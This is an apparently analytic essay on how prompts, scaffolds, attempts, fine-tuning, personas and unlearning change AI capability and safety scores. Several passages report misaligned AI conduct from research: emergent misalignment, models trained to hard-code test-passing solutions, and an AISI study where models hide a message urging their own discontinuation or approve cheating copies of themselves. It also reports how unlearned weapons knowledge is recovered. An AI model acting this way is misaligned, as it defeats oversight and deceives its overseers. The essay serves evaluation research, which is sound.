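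The two results are not fully comparable, because one attempt in h1 can be very long and the earlier study used only part of the benchmark. Moalla and colleagues therefore also compared harnesses at equal cost on 100 of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older harness and better in h1, partly because it used the tools more efficiently there. As with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on GAIA, the harness determined which model seemed more capable.

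Testers can avoid many failures of this kind without already knowing what a model can do. They can give it the tools a human expert would use, and check its failed attempts for signs that it hit a length limit or misunderstood the task. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved GPT-3's results, which showed how much the choice of prompt can lower a model's score, but Meta's test still forbade written reasoning two years later.

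### Abilities that appear only with more attempts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics student, and Liam Price later got the same model to solve one, which concerns hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points).

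Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that the organisation then gave the problem to other models in a new scaffold, with four tries each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. If GPT-5.4 Pro was about as reliable as GPT-5.4, it would have failed a single attempt half the time, so an early failure is weak evidence that it lacked the ability. Chance is only a probable explanation for the failure, though, because Barreto and Price may also have used a better prompt than Epoch AI did.

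When many people use a model, they are likely to find abilities that testers missed, even if none of them improves on the testers' methods. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed, while a thousand users who each try once can expect about ten successes.

Adamczewski and Bloom measured the effect of further attempts on their 68 conjectures. They used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, so this is not an ability found after release, but they reported the failures as well as the successes. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300, the model solved two. With further attempts, many with larger budgets, it solved five:

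| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Erdős 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Erdős 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Erdős 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Erdős 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than the original limit of $300. Repeating the standard test might not have found them, because the model needed longer attempts as well as more of them. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard test. The extra work didn't help with most of the conjectures. The model made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved ones, two to five on each, and all failed.

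The remedy is to repeat the test and publish the number of attempts and the budget for each. Repetition matters most when success is easy to recognise, as with a computer-checked proof or a working cyberattack.

### Scores that were too high

More tools and attempts also give a model more chances to find a flaw in the test. In the Naptime experiment, many programs in the second group contained a check that crashed whenever it read a character other than a letter or digit. A model could pass by sending any such character, without finding the intended memory error. After Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-20 score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. So even a best score can fall if someone discovers that some successes should not have counted.

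Computer-checked proofs have a similar weakness, because the computer checks a proof only against the statement as written. Moalla and colleagues ran their harness on a public library of conjectures translated into Lean, and it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved. The translation had left out a condition, so the model had correctly disproved a different statement. It also settled eight problems the library listed as open, but a tester who counted every accepted answer would have overestimated its ability.

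Other scores are too high because the answers, or something close to them, were already available. Huang and Yang cite an analysis that found very similar problems online for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a high-school competition that developers often use to test their models. A model could therefore have scored up to 27% by adapting existing solutions.

In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one particularly hard FrontierMath problem. It had apparently found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work, and the person who wrote the problem had not known about the paper. Epoch AI allows models to search the literature, so the answer counted, but it is better evidence of skill at searching than of the mathematical skill the problem was meant to test.

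Some celebrated research results have also involved problems that had already been solved. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature.

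### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Counting such cases would probably overstate how often release tests miss important abilities, because people publish surprises, while a retest that confirms the original score attracts little attention. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the same problem in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In a social media post, Tao adds that users and companies have little reason to report that a model made no progress, and that such reports spread less widely.

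The few available counts of failures show how strong the effect can be. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1 to 2% of attempts succeeded. In a Google DeepMind study, the company's research agent Aletheia worked on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and solved four by itself. Another count, from a screening of 700 problems, is 13, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this includes solutions found in the literature and that some of the 700 may not have been open.

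*Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) lists several results that mathematicians obtained from GPT-5 Pro in the months after its release, including a counterexample to a conjecture from 2013. In one case, the model solved three of the five open questions that two researchers submitted. The researchers chose these questions themselves, so the success rate may not be representative.

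Even a perfect record of attempts would show only how often models solve hard problems, not how often release tests underestimate what models can do. Measuring that would require choosing a set of release scores in advance, retesting each model with the same extra effort, and publishing every result. In the cases above, people instead looked back at the earlier tests after a striking result had appeared.

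Some retests confirm the first score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems (13%) when staff typed them into the ordinary web app, and six again in Epoch AI's own scaffold. The two sets only partly overlapped, so the runs solved eight problems (17%) between them.

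## Models trained or told to behave differently: what happens to their abilities

Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or telling it what role to play. Under the capability-robustness assumption, its abilities should stay the same, and average scores on standard exams mostly do. Abilities are less stable when the model has only just learned them, when a small model plays a role, or when the training aims to remove knowledge. Even removed knowledge often remains in the weights, but making it usable again may take more training.

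### Exam scores before and after behavioural training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's replies to make it more helpful and less willing to assist with harmful requests. On multiple-choice questions from 28 exams, the model averaged 73.7% before this training and 74.0% after it.

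Scores rose on 13 of the exams and fell on 15. Chemistry went from 58.3% to 71.7%, a gain of eight questions out of 60, and microeconomics went from 90.0% to 76.7%, a loss of four out of 30. Changes that small could easily be chance. The prompts contained solved examples with explanations, which showed the earlier version of the model how to answer. OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its method for them probably favored a model that follows instructions. The training seems to have left exam knowledge intact, but someone who gave both versions a question without solved examples would probably have seen a larger difference.

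Some training changes behaviour far more drastically, as in emergent misalignment, where a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code after training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect.

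*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They scored somewhat lower on GPQA and MMLU than the original model. But a model trained on secure code, which did not become misaligned, scored no better, so the loss probably came from the narrow training and not from the misalignment. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt used only during training called the model a malicious, evil assistant. This removed most of the misalignment, and the model's scores did not differ significantly from those of the misaligned model.

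Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern associated with a trait to its internal activity. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined steering during fine-tuning, which is meant to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait. When the trait was making up facts, steering cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points on three models, while MMLU scores stayed essentially the same. Both measures are averages, so the difference in how much they changed can't come from scoring capability by its maximum. Steering against flattery, however, changed the safety results only slightly.

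Steering can also change MMLU scores. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, at several steering strengths. The largest change was below 5 points in ten of twelve comparisons, but two models' MMLU scores changed by 8.5 and 12.3 points. Another model scored only 22% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its unchanged score doesn't show whether it lost knowledge.

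Exam scores can also stay the same while a model becomes less accurate in conversation. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite several thousand chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. Four of the five kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, while the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models' propensity to refuse harmful requests also stayed about the same.

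However, the warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions more often, by 7.4 points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the warm models' extra errors.

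The warm models probably still knew the answers, since lost knowledge would be missing regardless of the user's mood. The training probably changed how they chose between a correct answer and a pleasing one. This doesn't explain everything, because the 7.4-point gap appeared on plain questions, where the user had expressed no feelings or beliefs. Testing only MMLU would suggest that the models' abilities had survived, while testing only the medical questions, where errors rose by 8.6 points, would suggest that they had declined.

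### A skill learned in one style and tested in another

These exams mostly test what a model learned in its original training, but inoculation prompting works only if the model also keeps the skills it learns in later training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. For example, some training prompts told the model to hard-code solutions that would pass the tests. When tested without these instructions, models showed less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the new skills.

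The LessWrong post that identified this condition for inoculation prompting tested it in a more controlled way, by teaching a model each task in one style of answer and then asking for another. The researchers chose three tasks that the models could not already do, or could do only in part:

- Recent facts: 1,429 questions about events in 2024. The main model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had a knowledge cutoff that fell partway through that year, so about half of the questions were new to it.
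- Table lookup: one table turns Greek letters into numbers and another turns numbers into colours. If α is 9 and β is 4, the model has to subtract and give the colour for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change with every question, so the model has to learn the rule from examples.
- Chess: puzzles with a known best continuation.

The researchers also used three pairs of styles: bold or plain text, a hedging or confident tone, and step-by-step reasoning or a direct answer. In each run, the model learned two tasks in opposite styles, such as table lookup in bold and recent facts in plain text. The researchers then tested each task in both styles and calculated a performance gap, where 0 means the model did equally well in the style it had not practised for that task and 1 means it could not do the task in that style at all.

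| Styles | Recent facts and table lookup | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Bold or plain | Gap close to 0 | Substantial gap, with usable results for only about 1,000 training steps |
| Hedging or confident | Gap close to 0 | Substantial gap |
| Reasoning or direct | On facts, the gap grew steadily when a model trained to reason had to answer directly | Almost no usable results |

Results became unusable when the model followed the requested style in fewer than half of its replies. A model trained to answer chess puzzles in bold might keep using bold whatever the prompt asked for, so its score would not measure how well it solves the puzzles in plain text. This problem also weakens the good results for bold and plain text on the two simpler tasks, because the model soon began to ignore the style instruction there too.

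The result for reasoning is easier to interpret. Answering a question about a recent event doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, but the model had apparently learned to rely on the text it wrote before its answer. When it had to answer immediately, it could no longer use some of what it had learned.

On chess, the gap between the practised and unpractised styles grew sharply after 5,000 training steps. This result must come from the hedging and confident styles, because the usable results for bold text end much earlier. Performance in the unpractised style had been flat or rising slowly until then, but afterwards it fell, even though a cautious tone should not make a chess move harder to find. The model's skill seems to have become tied to the style in which it practised.

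Chess was the hardest task, so new skills may transfer less well as tasks get harder. But chess also required longer answers, and one hard task isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The model learned by imitating examples, whereas developers now teach many advanced skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. More generally, Riché and Warncke (2026) warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that studies of this kind can mislead when the training prompts differ from the test prompts, especially if the method under study causes the difference. In the chess experiment, the model had never seen a puzzle together with an instruction to use the other style, so some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than the style itself.

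### Telling a model to be an expert

An instruction can lower a model's capability score without any change to its weights. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models prompts that described them as experts in fields such as mathematics or writing. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and to 66.3% with the longest.

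In one example, Mistral-7B had to give the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it noted that only one of the 36 outcomes is too low and correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine outcomes as too low.

Personas also changed how often models refused harmful requests. The table shows both effects, in per cent, when each model had a persona suited to the task. The refusal figures are averages over three sets of harmful requests. The last two models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

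| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, persona | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average capability score moved by 22 points and the refusal rate by 9, the opposite of what we would expect if capabilities were more stable than propensities. However, its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. The persona therefore probably made it favour particular answer letters or reply in a form that the marking could not handle, as happened with some of the prompt formats tested in 2023.

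Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. Averaged over all 12 personas, most of which did not match the question, MMLU scores fell by about as much, so the drop may come more from the extra text than from the expert description. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

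The loss disappears when the persona is removed. A tester looking for the best prompt, as the optimisers in the leaderboard rerun did, would leave the persona out, so the model's best score would not change.

### Removing knowledge on purpose

Human-feedback training and personas are meant to change behaviour, so it is not too surprising that a model's knowledge mostly survives them. In unlearning, researchers try to remove knowledge by training a finished model further so that it can no longer answer questions on a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve its other knowledge and abilities. They often measure the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

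By this measure, unlearning can work very well. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the original model scored 43.3% on the cybersecurity questions and 63.9% on the biology questions. With one family of methods, every version fell to between 25% and 30%, close to guessing, while MMLU scores fell only from 58.4% to between 52% and 56%. So fine-tuning that targets a capability can change it a great deal.

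The knowledge often comes back, though. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the questions together with an unlearning method, already reported that an unlearned model's performance recovered after fine-tuning on cybersecurity text that the method was supposed to leave alone. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a small number of examples from the removed subject or a related one fully restored the knowledge.

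Retraining a model on the removed material could teach it the subject again rather than restore knowledge it still had. To distinguish the two, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) retrained unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 examples, taken either from the removed material, from separate material the models were meant to keep, or from Wikipedia articles with almost no dangerous content. If a model can answer questions about pathogens again after being retrained on unrelated articles, it can't have learned the answers from them.

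Unlearned models can recover lost knowledge after retraining on unrelated text. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, reports that small amounts of harmless text can be enough. *Beyond Forgetting* found that training on biology restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which a biology text is unlikely to teach. But recovery is not always complete. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models still performed well below the original after training on Wikipedia text. How much knowledge comes back probably depends on both the unlearning method and the retraining.

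Researchers can also look for removed knowledge inside the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes models edited to stop them from reproducing a memorised secret. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited models. Training on the secret also brought it back in one to three steps, but this is weak evidence on its own that the secret had survived, since a model might learn one short text almost as quickly if it had never seen it.

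Knowledge that a model never acquired is much harder to bring out. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models on data from which they had removed text on dangerous biology. Their general abilities did not suffer, and their knowledge of those topics stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens. But unlearned models have recovered lost knowledge after a handful of examples, which suggests that most unlearning blocks access to knowledge without erasing it.

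### Recoverable with training, or usable without it

An ability can persist in the sense that a suitable prompt still brings it out, or only in the sense that further training would restore it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested both possibilities on Yi-6B, a small open model. Unlearning lowered its score on the removed material from 78.90 to 0.00. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the score to 0.01, and prompts written to extract the knowledge or get around the model's safeguards raised it to 0.03. Retraining, which requires access to the weights, raised it to 78.21, so testing with prompts alone would have missed an ability that could be restored almost completely.

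Good evidence therefore supports the claim that abilities remain recoverable, at least for knowledge from a model's original training. The stronger claim, that they remain usable without more training, holds for average exam scores after human-feedback training and most steering. It fails for the knowledge removed from Yi-6B and holds only partly for the chess skills in the LessWrong experiment.

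Suppressed propensities can also be recovered. Models that Tan and colleagues trained with inoculation prompts behaved well by default, but readily gave misaligned answers when a new system prompt told them that they were evil. Telling them that they wrote insecure code also drew out some misaligned answers. A single sentence brought out this propensity, whereas recovering Yi-6B's knowledge required retraining.

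## Safety scores under the same changes of format and scaffold

Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on GAIA by 28 points, and changing the layout of a prompt moved some older models' scores by far more. To find out whether propensities are less stable than capabilities, researchers have to make the same changes to tests of both. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) comes closest to this. It varied the scaffold and the answer format on safety benchmarks and, as controls, on two sets of factual questions. Some safety scores moved more than the controls and others moved less. Part of the movement in the safety scores came from questions that test knowledge or reading rather than a propensity.

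### Four safety tests, four configurations

Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,617 questions from four kinds of test:

- BBQ, multiple-choice questions about short passages, which tests for social bias.
- TruthfulQA, multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Sycophancy questions, in which a person states their views and then asks for the model's opinion. A sycophantic model picks the answer that the person would like.
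- XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model should refuse only the harmful ones.

Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools, such as a calculator. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed the answer, and the model could then revise it once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts.

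This produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the rest came from the wrong version of Gemini. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. A program marked about four fifths of the responses by comparing the chosen option with the answer key. A language model judged the others after software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them. The study first appeared in February 2026, and a revision in October changed several figures.

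According to the revised figures, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within 2 points of direct answers, a margin Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 questions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered the score by 5.6 points when Opus was left out.

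The figure of one in 14 depends heavily on the mix of questions. Map-reduce caused one extra failure for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and one for every 12 on BBQ. Sycophancy hardly changed on average, and the score for refusing the right requests rose by 8.4 points. Most of the apparent loss of safety comes from TruthfulQA, which depends largely on knowing the facts. Without it, the average loss would have been only about 1.5 points.

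### How map-reduce loses part of a question

Suppose a model reads a passage in which Robert and Margaret both apply for an engineering job, and is asked which of them was bad at maths. The options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage has no information about their maths ability. In map-reduce, the model first breaks the task into smaller questions. Separate calls to the same model, called workers, then each answer one of these without seeing the original question or its options. A final call receives the full question and the workers' answers, and chooses an option. If a worker that never saw the "not answerable" option guesses "Margaret", the final call may adopt that guess.

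Gringras traced what reached the workers in 150 cases. In 75 of them, the input to the splitting step contained signs of answer options. Such signs reached the first worker in no cases, the second in three and the third in five.

In a follow-up experiment with five of the models, Gringras used a scaffold that sent the whole question to three workers and then combined their answers. This made almost no difference to the scores. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. When they had to answer in their own words, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. Making several calls can therefore be harmless if each one includes the whole question. In the February version, Gringras concluded from such comparisons that map-reduce lowers scores mainly by changing the format of the question. But this scaffold never withheld anything from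 the workers, as Gringras acknowledges in the revision, so the result doesn't show how much of the map-reduce loss came from missing options.

A better test was to give the options back to the map-reduce workers. The table shows the number of safe answers to 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
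| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so the instruction may have helped too. Missing content probably explains much of the loss for most models.

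On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average share of independent answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that some of the smaller questions repeated the person's political views or values. Opus gave an independent answer 18.7% of the time when its smaller questions repeated them, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the two groups contained different questions, so the repetition may not be the cause.

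### From multiple choice to open answers

The follow-up experiment also compared two formats of the same 220 questions. In one, the model chose from a list of options, and in the other it wrote its own answer. The questions included 50 from MMLU and 10 about how AI models work, neither of which tests a safety property. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers, in per cent, and the difference in points:

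| Questions | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Here both kinds of score come from the same models under the same change of format and use the same unit, so comparing them directly is reasonable. MMLU scores moved more than BBQ or TruthfulQA scores and about half as much as sycophancy scores. If propensities were generally much less stable than capabilities, all three safety scores should have moved more than MMLU.

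The differences reflect marking as well as format. A program checked the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, using separate rules for each benchmark. Some MMLU questions also made little sense without their options. When Gringras left out three whose wording referred to the options, the gap for direct answers fell from 8.8 points to 6.0. The post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's account of the February version, gave a different BBQ gap of 16.2 points.

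For sycophancy, the format may change the behaviour itself. A multiple-choice question shows the model the answer that would please the person, while an open question requires it to come up with its own reply. Opus 4.6 gave independent answers to 42.1% of the questions with options and 75.0% without. GPT-5.2's rate rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so GPT-5.2 ranked first with options and Opus 4.6 ranked first without them.

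Gringras also ran 500 of the questions about AI models through the original scaffolds. Map-reduce lowered the average by only 0.8 points, but this is a weak control for the large loss on TruthfulQA. The questions had two options, such as yes and no, so a worker probably lost little by not seeing the options. Opus 4.6 scored 49.2% when it answered directly, which is no better than guessing. Although the average barely changed, 30.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

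### When a safety benchmark tests ability

In half of the BBQ questions, the passage contains the answer. It might say that Robert failed his maths exam. The correct response is "Robert", and a model that answers "not answerable" counts as unsafe even though it has shown no prejudice. These questions test reading comprehension and whether the model commits to an answer.

Adding the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages without an answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages with one. The models had apparently become too cautious. Gringras investigated this with chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by no more than 4 points in any model. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. When the passage gave the answer, the share of "unknown"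 responses rose from 9.4% without the chain to 31.6% with it.

Most of the lost accuracy was on passages that contained the answer, although the February post describes this result as making "bias worse". On TruthfulQA, strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's score, by up to 18.7 points. Instructions to be more careful can therefore raise one safety score and lower another.

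The refusal test is closer to a pure measure of propensity, and it has no answer options that could be lost, but map-reduce still changed its results. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement. Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which is worse. Splitting a request into parts may make it seem less dangerous.

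### Rewordings that change the meaning and rewordings that don't

A small project in mid-2026 tried to find out which kinds of rewording affect alignment tests most. It covered 14 models and 26 variations, from typing errors to changes of tone, applied to seven prompts about honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. The researchers expected changes of tone to matter more than typing errors, but the results were too noisy to show this. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed most models' scores by more than repeating the same prompt did. The only variation with a consistent effect in that test was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. With so few prompts and four repeats of each variation, the project could easily have missed other effects.

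Instructions about safety can have a much larger effect. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested five models on 36 biology prompts under four system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Most of the variation came from a system prompt that explicitly stressed safety restrictions. A model that refuses more often under that prompt may be following instructions, so these ranges are not comparable with the effect of punctuation on capability scores. A fair comparison would need to use the same neutral layouts and the same measure of spread for both kinds of test.

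### Twelve features of a situation

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measured how features of a situation affect unsanctioned behaviour (actions the people in charge would disapprove of). In one of its 11 simulated environments, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times, varying 12 features at random.

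Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an AI pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to replace the AI, a conflict between its goals and the company's, and whether someone would review its actions. The non-strategic features included instructions to act independently, the date, and the name of the tag for the model's reasoning.

To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much each improved a statistical prediction of the model's behaviour. Let S be the improvement from the strategic features alone, N the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone, and B the improvement from both together. The share due to strategic features is then

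$$\frac{S-N+B}{2B}$$

For example, if S is 60, N is 50 and B is 100, the share is 55%. The actual average share was slightly over half, and most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30% and 70%.

The largest non-strategic effects came from explicit instructions, either to avoid misaligned actions or to act independently. Changing the name of the tag had very little effect, and rephrasing the user's instructions had practically none. So the rough equality does not mean that trivial details matter as much as threats and conflicts, and the propensities in this study were steady under the changes most like reformatting a capability test.

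However, that steadiness was observed in environments designed to produce misbehaviour. In the first versions, the models typically never misbehaved, so Järviniemi and colleagues reworked the environments until some did. Some models still had a rate of zero in certain environments, and the rate can stay at zero even if a model gets closer to misbehaving or further from it.

Ability also affected these results. In one environment, the model must check records of other copies of itself for cheating and decide whether to stop their deployment. Many models missed the cheating because they hadn't read all the records, yet their approval still counted as unsanctioned behaviour. When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the behaviour was open to interpretation, the strategic share fell substantially for the more capable half of the models.

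Järviniemi and colleagues report their effects as odds ratios rather than percentage points. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double them. Odds ratios prevent changes in rare behaviour from looking negligible, but they can't be compared directly with capability gaps in percentage points.

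The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In Gringras's format experiment, MMLU scores moved by almost twice as many points as BBQ scores. But the odds of a safe answer on BBQ rose about sevenfold, as unsafe answers fell from 34 to 5 out of 600, while the odds of a correct answer on MMLU changed by a factor of less than two.

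## Maximum and average scores: what the choice does to the comparison

The scoring rule can change a comparison between capabilities and propensities as much as the unit can. Testers often use the maximum score for capabilities and the average for propensities. A maximum over every possible context is constant by definition, and although a maximum over a few attempts can still vary, it hides most of the variation when success is fairly common. A fair comparison would use the same rule for both properties. No published study seems to have scored both properties under each rule while changing the context.

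### A maximum over every context

Let s(c) be a model's success rate in context c, which stands for one particular combination of prompt, scaffold and budget. Let C be the set of all the contexts a tester could use. The model's maximum is then

$$M = \max_{c \in C} s(c)$$

Suppose the model in the online shop example finds the right total in 30% of attempts without tools and 90% when it can run code, and no other context gives a higher score. Its maximum is 90%, even when the tester is running it without tools. Changing the context changes s(c) but not M, because M is the maximum over all contexts. A capability defined as M is therefore stable across prompts, scaffolds and budgets by definition. Sharkey and colleagues' absolute capabilities are constant for the same reason.

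The same argument applies to propensities. Let h(c) be the rate at which the shop model invents missing figures in context c. The maximum of h(c) over C is also constant, even if the model invents figures under only one strange prompt. So the fact that M is constant can't be a reason to think that capabilities are more stable than propensities.

Experiments can still answer three questions about a capability defined in this way:

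- How close do testers get to M? They try only a few of the contexts in C, so they may fall far short. With 20 attempts each, Glazunov and Brand got a best score of 0.20 from GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt and 1.00 with their own scaffold.
- Does training change M? The set C contains contexts, not weights, so nothing in the definition protects M from fine-tuning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, none of the prompts that the researchers tried brought back what Yi-6B had lost.
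- How much does s(c) vary across ordinary contexts? Romanou and colleagues found that extra quotation marks cost Llama-3.1-8B 21.6 points and GPT-5 less than one.

The last question matters most to ordinary users, and a maximum leaves it out completely. *State of What Art?* (2024) shows how much this can hide. The study tested 16 models with many rewordings of each instruction, about 240 per task on one of its benchmarks, and compared each model's maximum accuracy over the wordings with its average:

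$$\mathrm{MaxP} = \max_{i}\,\varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AvgP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i$$

Here ε_i is the model's accuracy with wording i, and n is the number of wordings. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum accuracy, at 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Taking the best of 240 results, each from a sample of 100 questions, raises the maximum somewhat by chance, but far too little to explain such a large gap.

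The paper recommends the maximum score to developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product, provided they check the chosen prompt on new questions. It recommends the average for measuring how well a model handles reworded prompts. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports both.

### The best of several attempts

A tester can also take the best of several attempts in the same context. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

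$$\text{best-of-}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The table applies this formula to three changes in the single-attempt rate:

| Change in the single-attempt rate | Attempts (k) | Best-of-k before | Best-of-k after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success rate falls from 50% to 25% | 10 | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| A behaviour becomes more common, from 5% to 20% | 50 | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| A rare success becomes less rare, from 0.1% to 0.2% | 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

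Someone who gets only one attempt would notice the fall from 50% to 25%, but a tester who reports the best of ten would see a drop of only 5.5 points and might conclude that the capability had hardly changed. The same rule also makes a propensity look more stable. If the shop model starts inventing figures in 20% of attempts instead of 5%, its best-of-50 score rises by less than 8 points.

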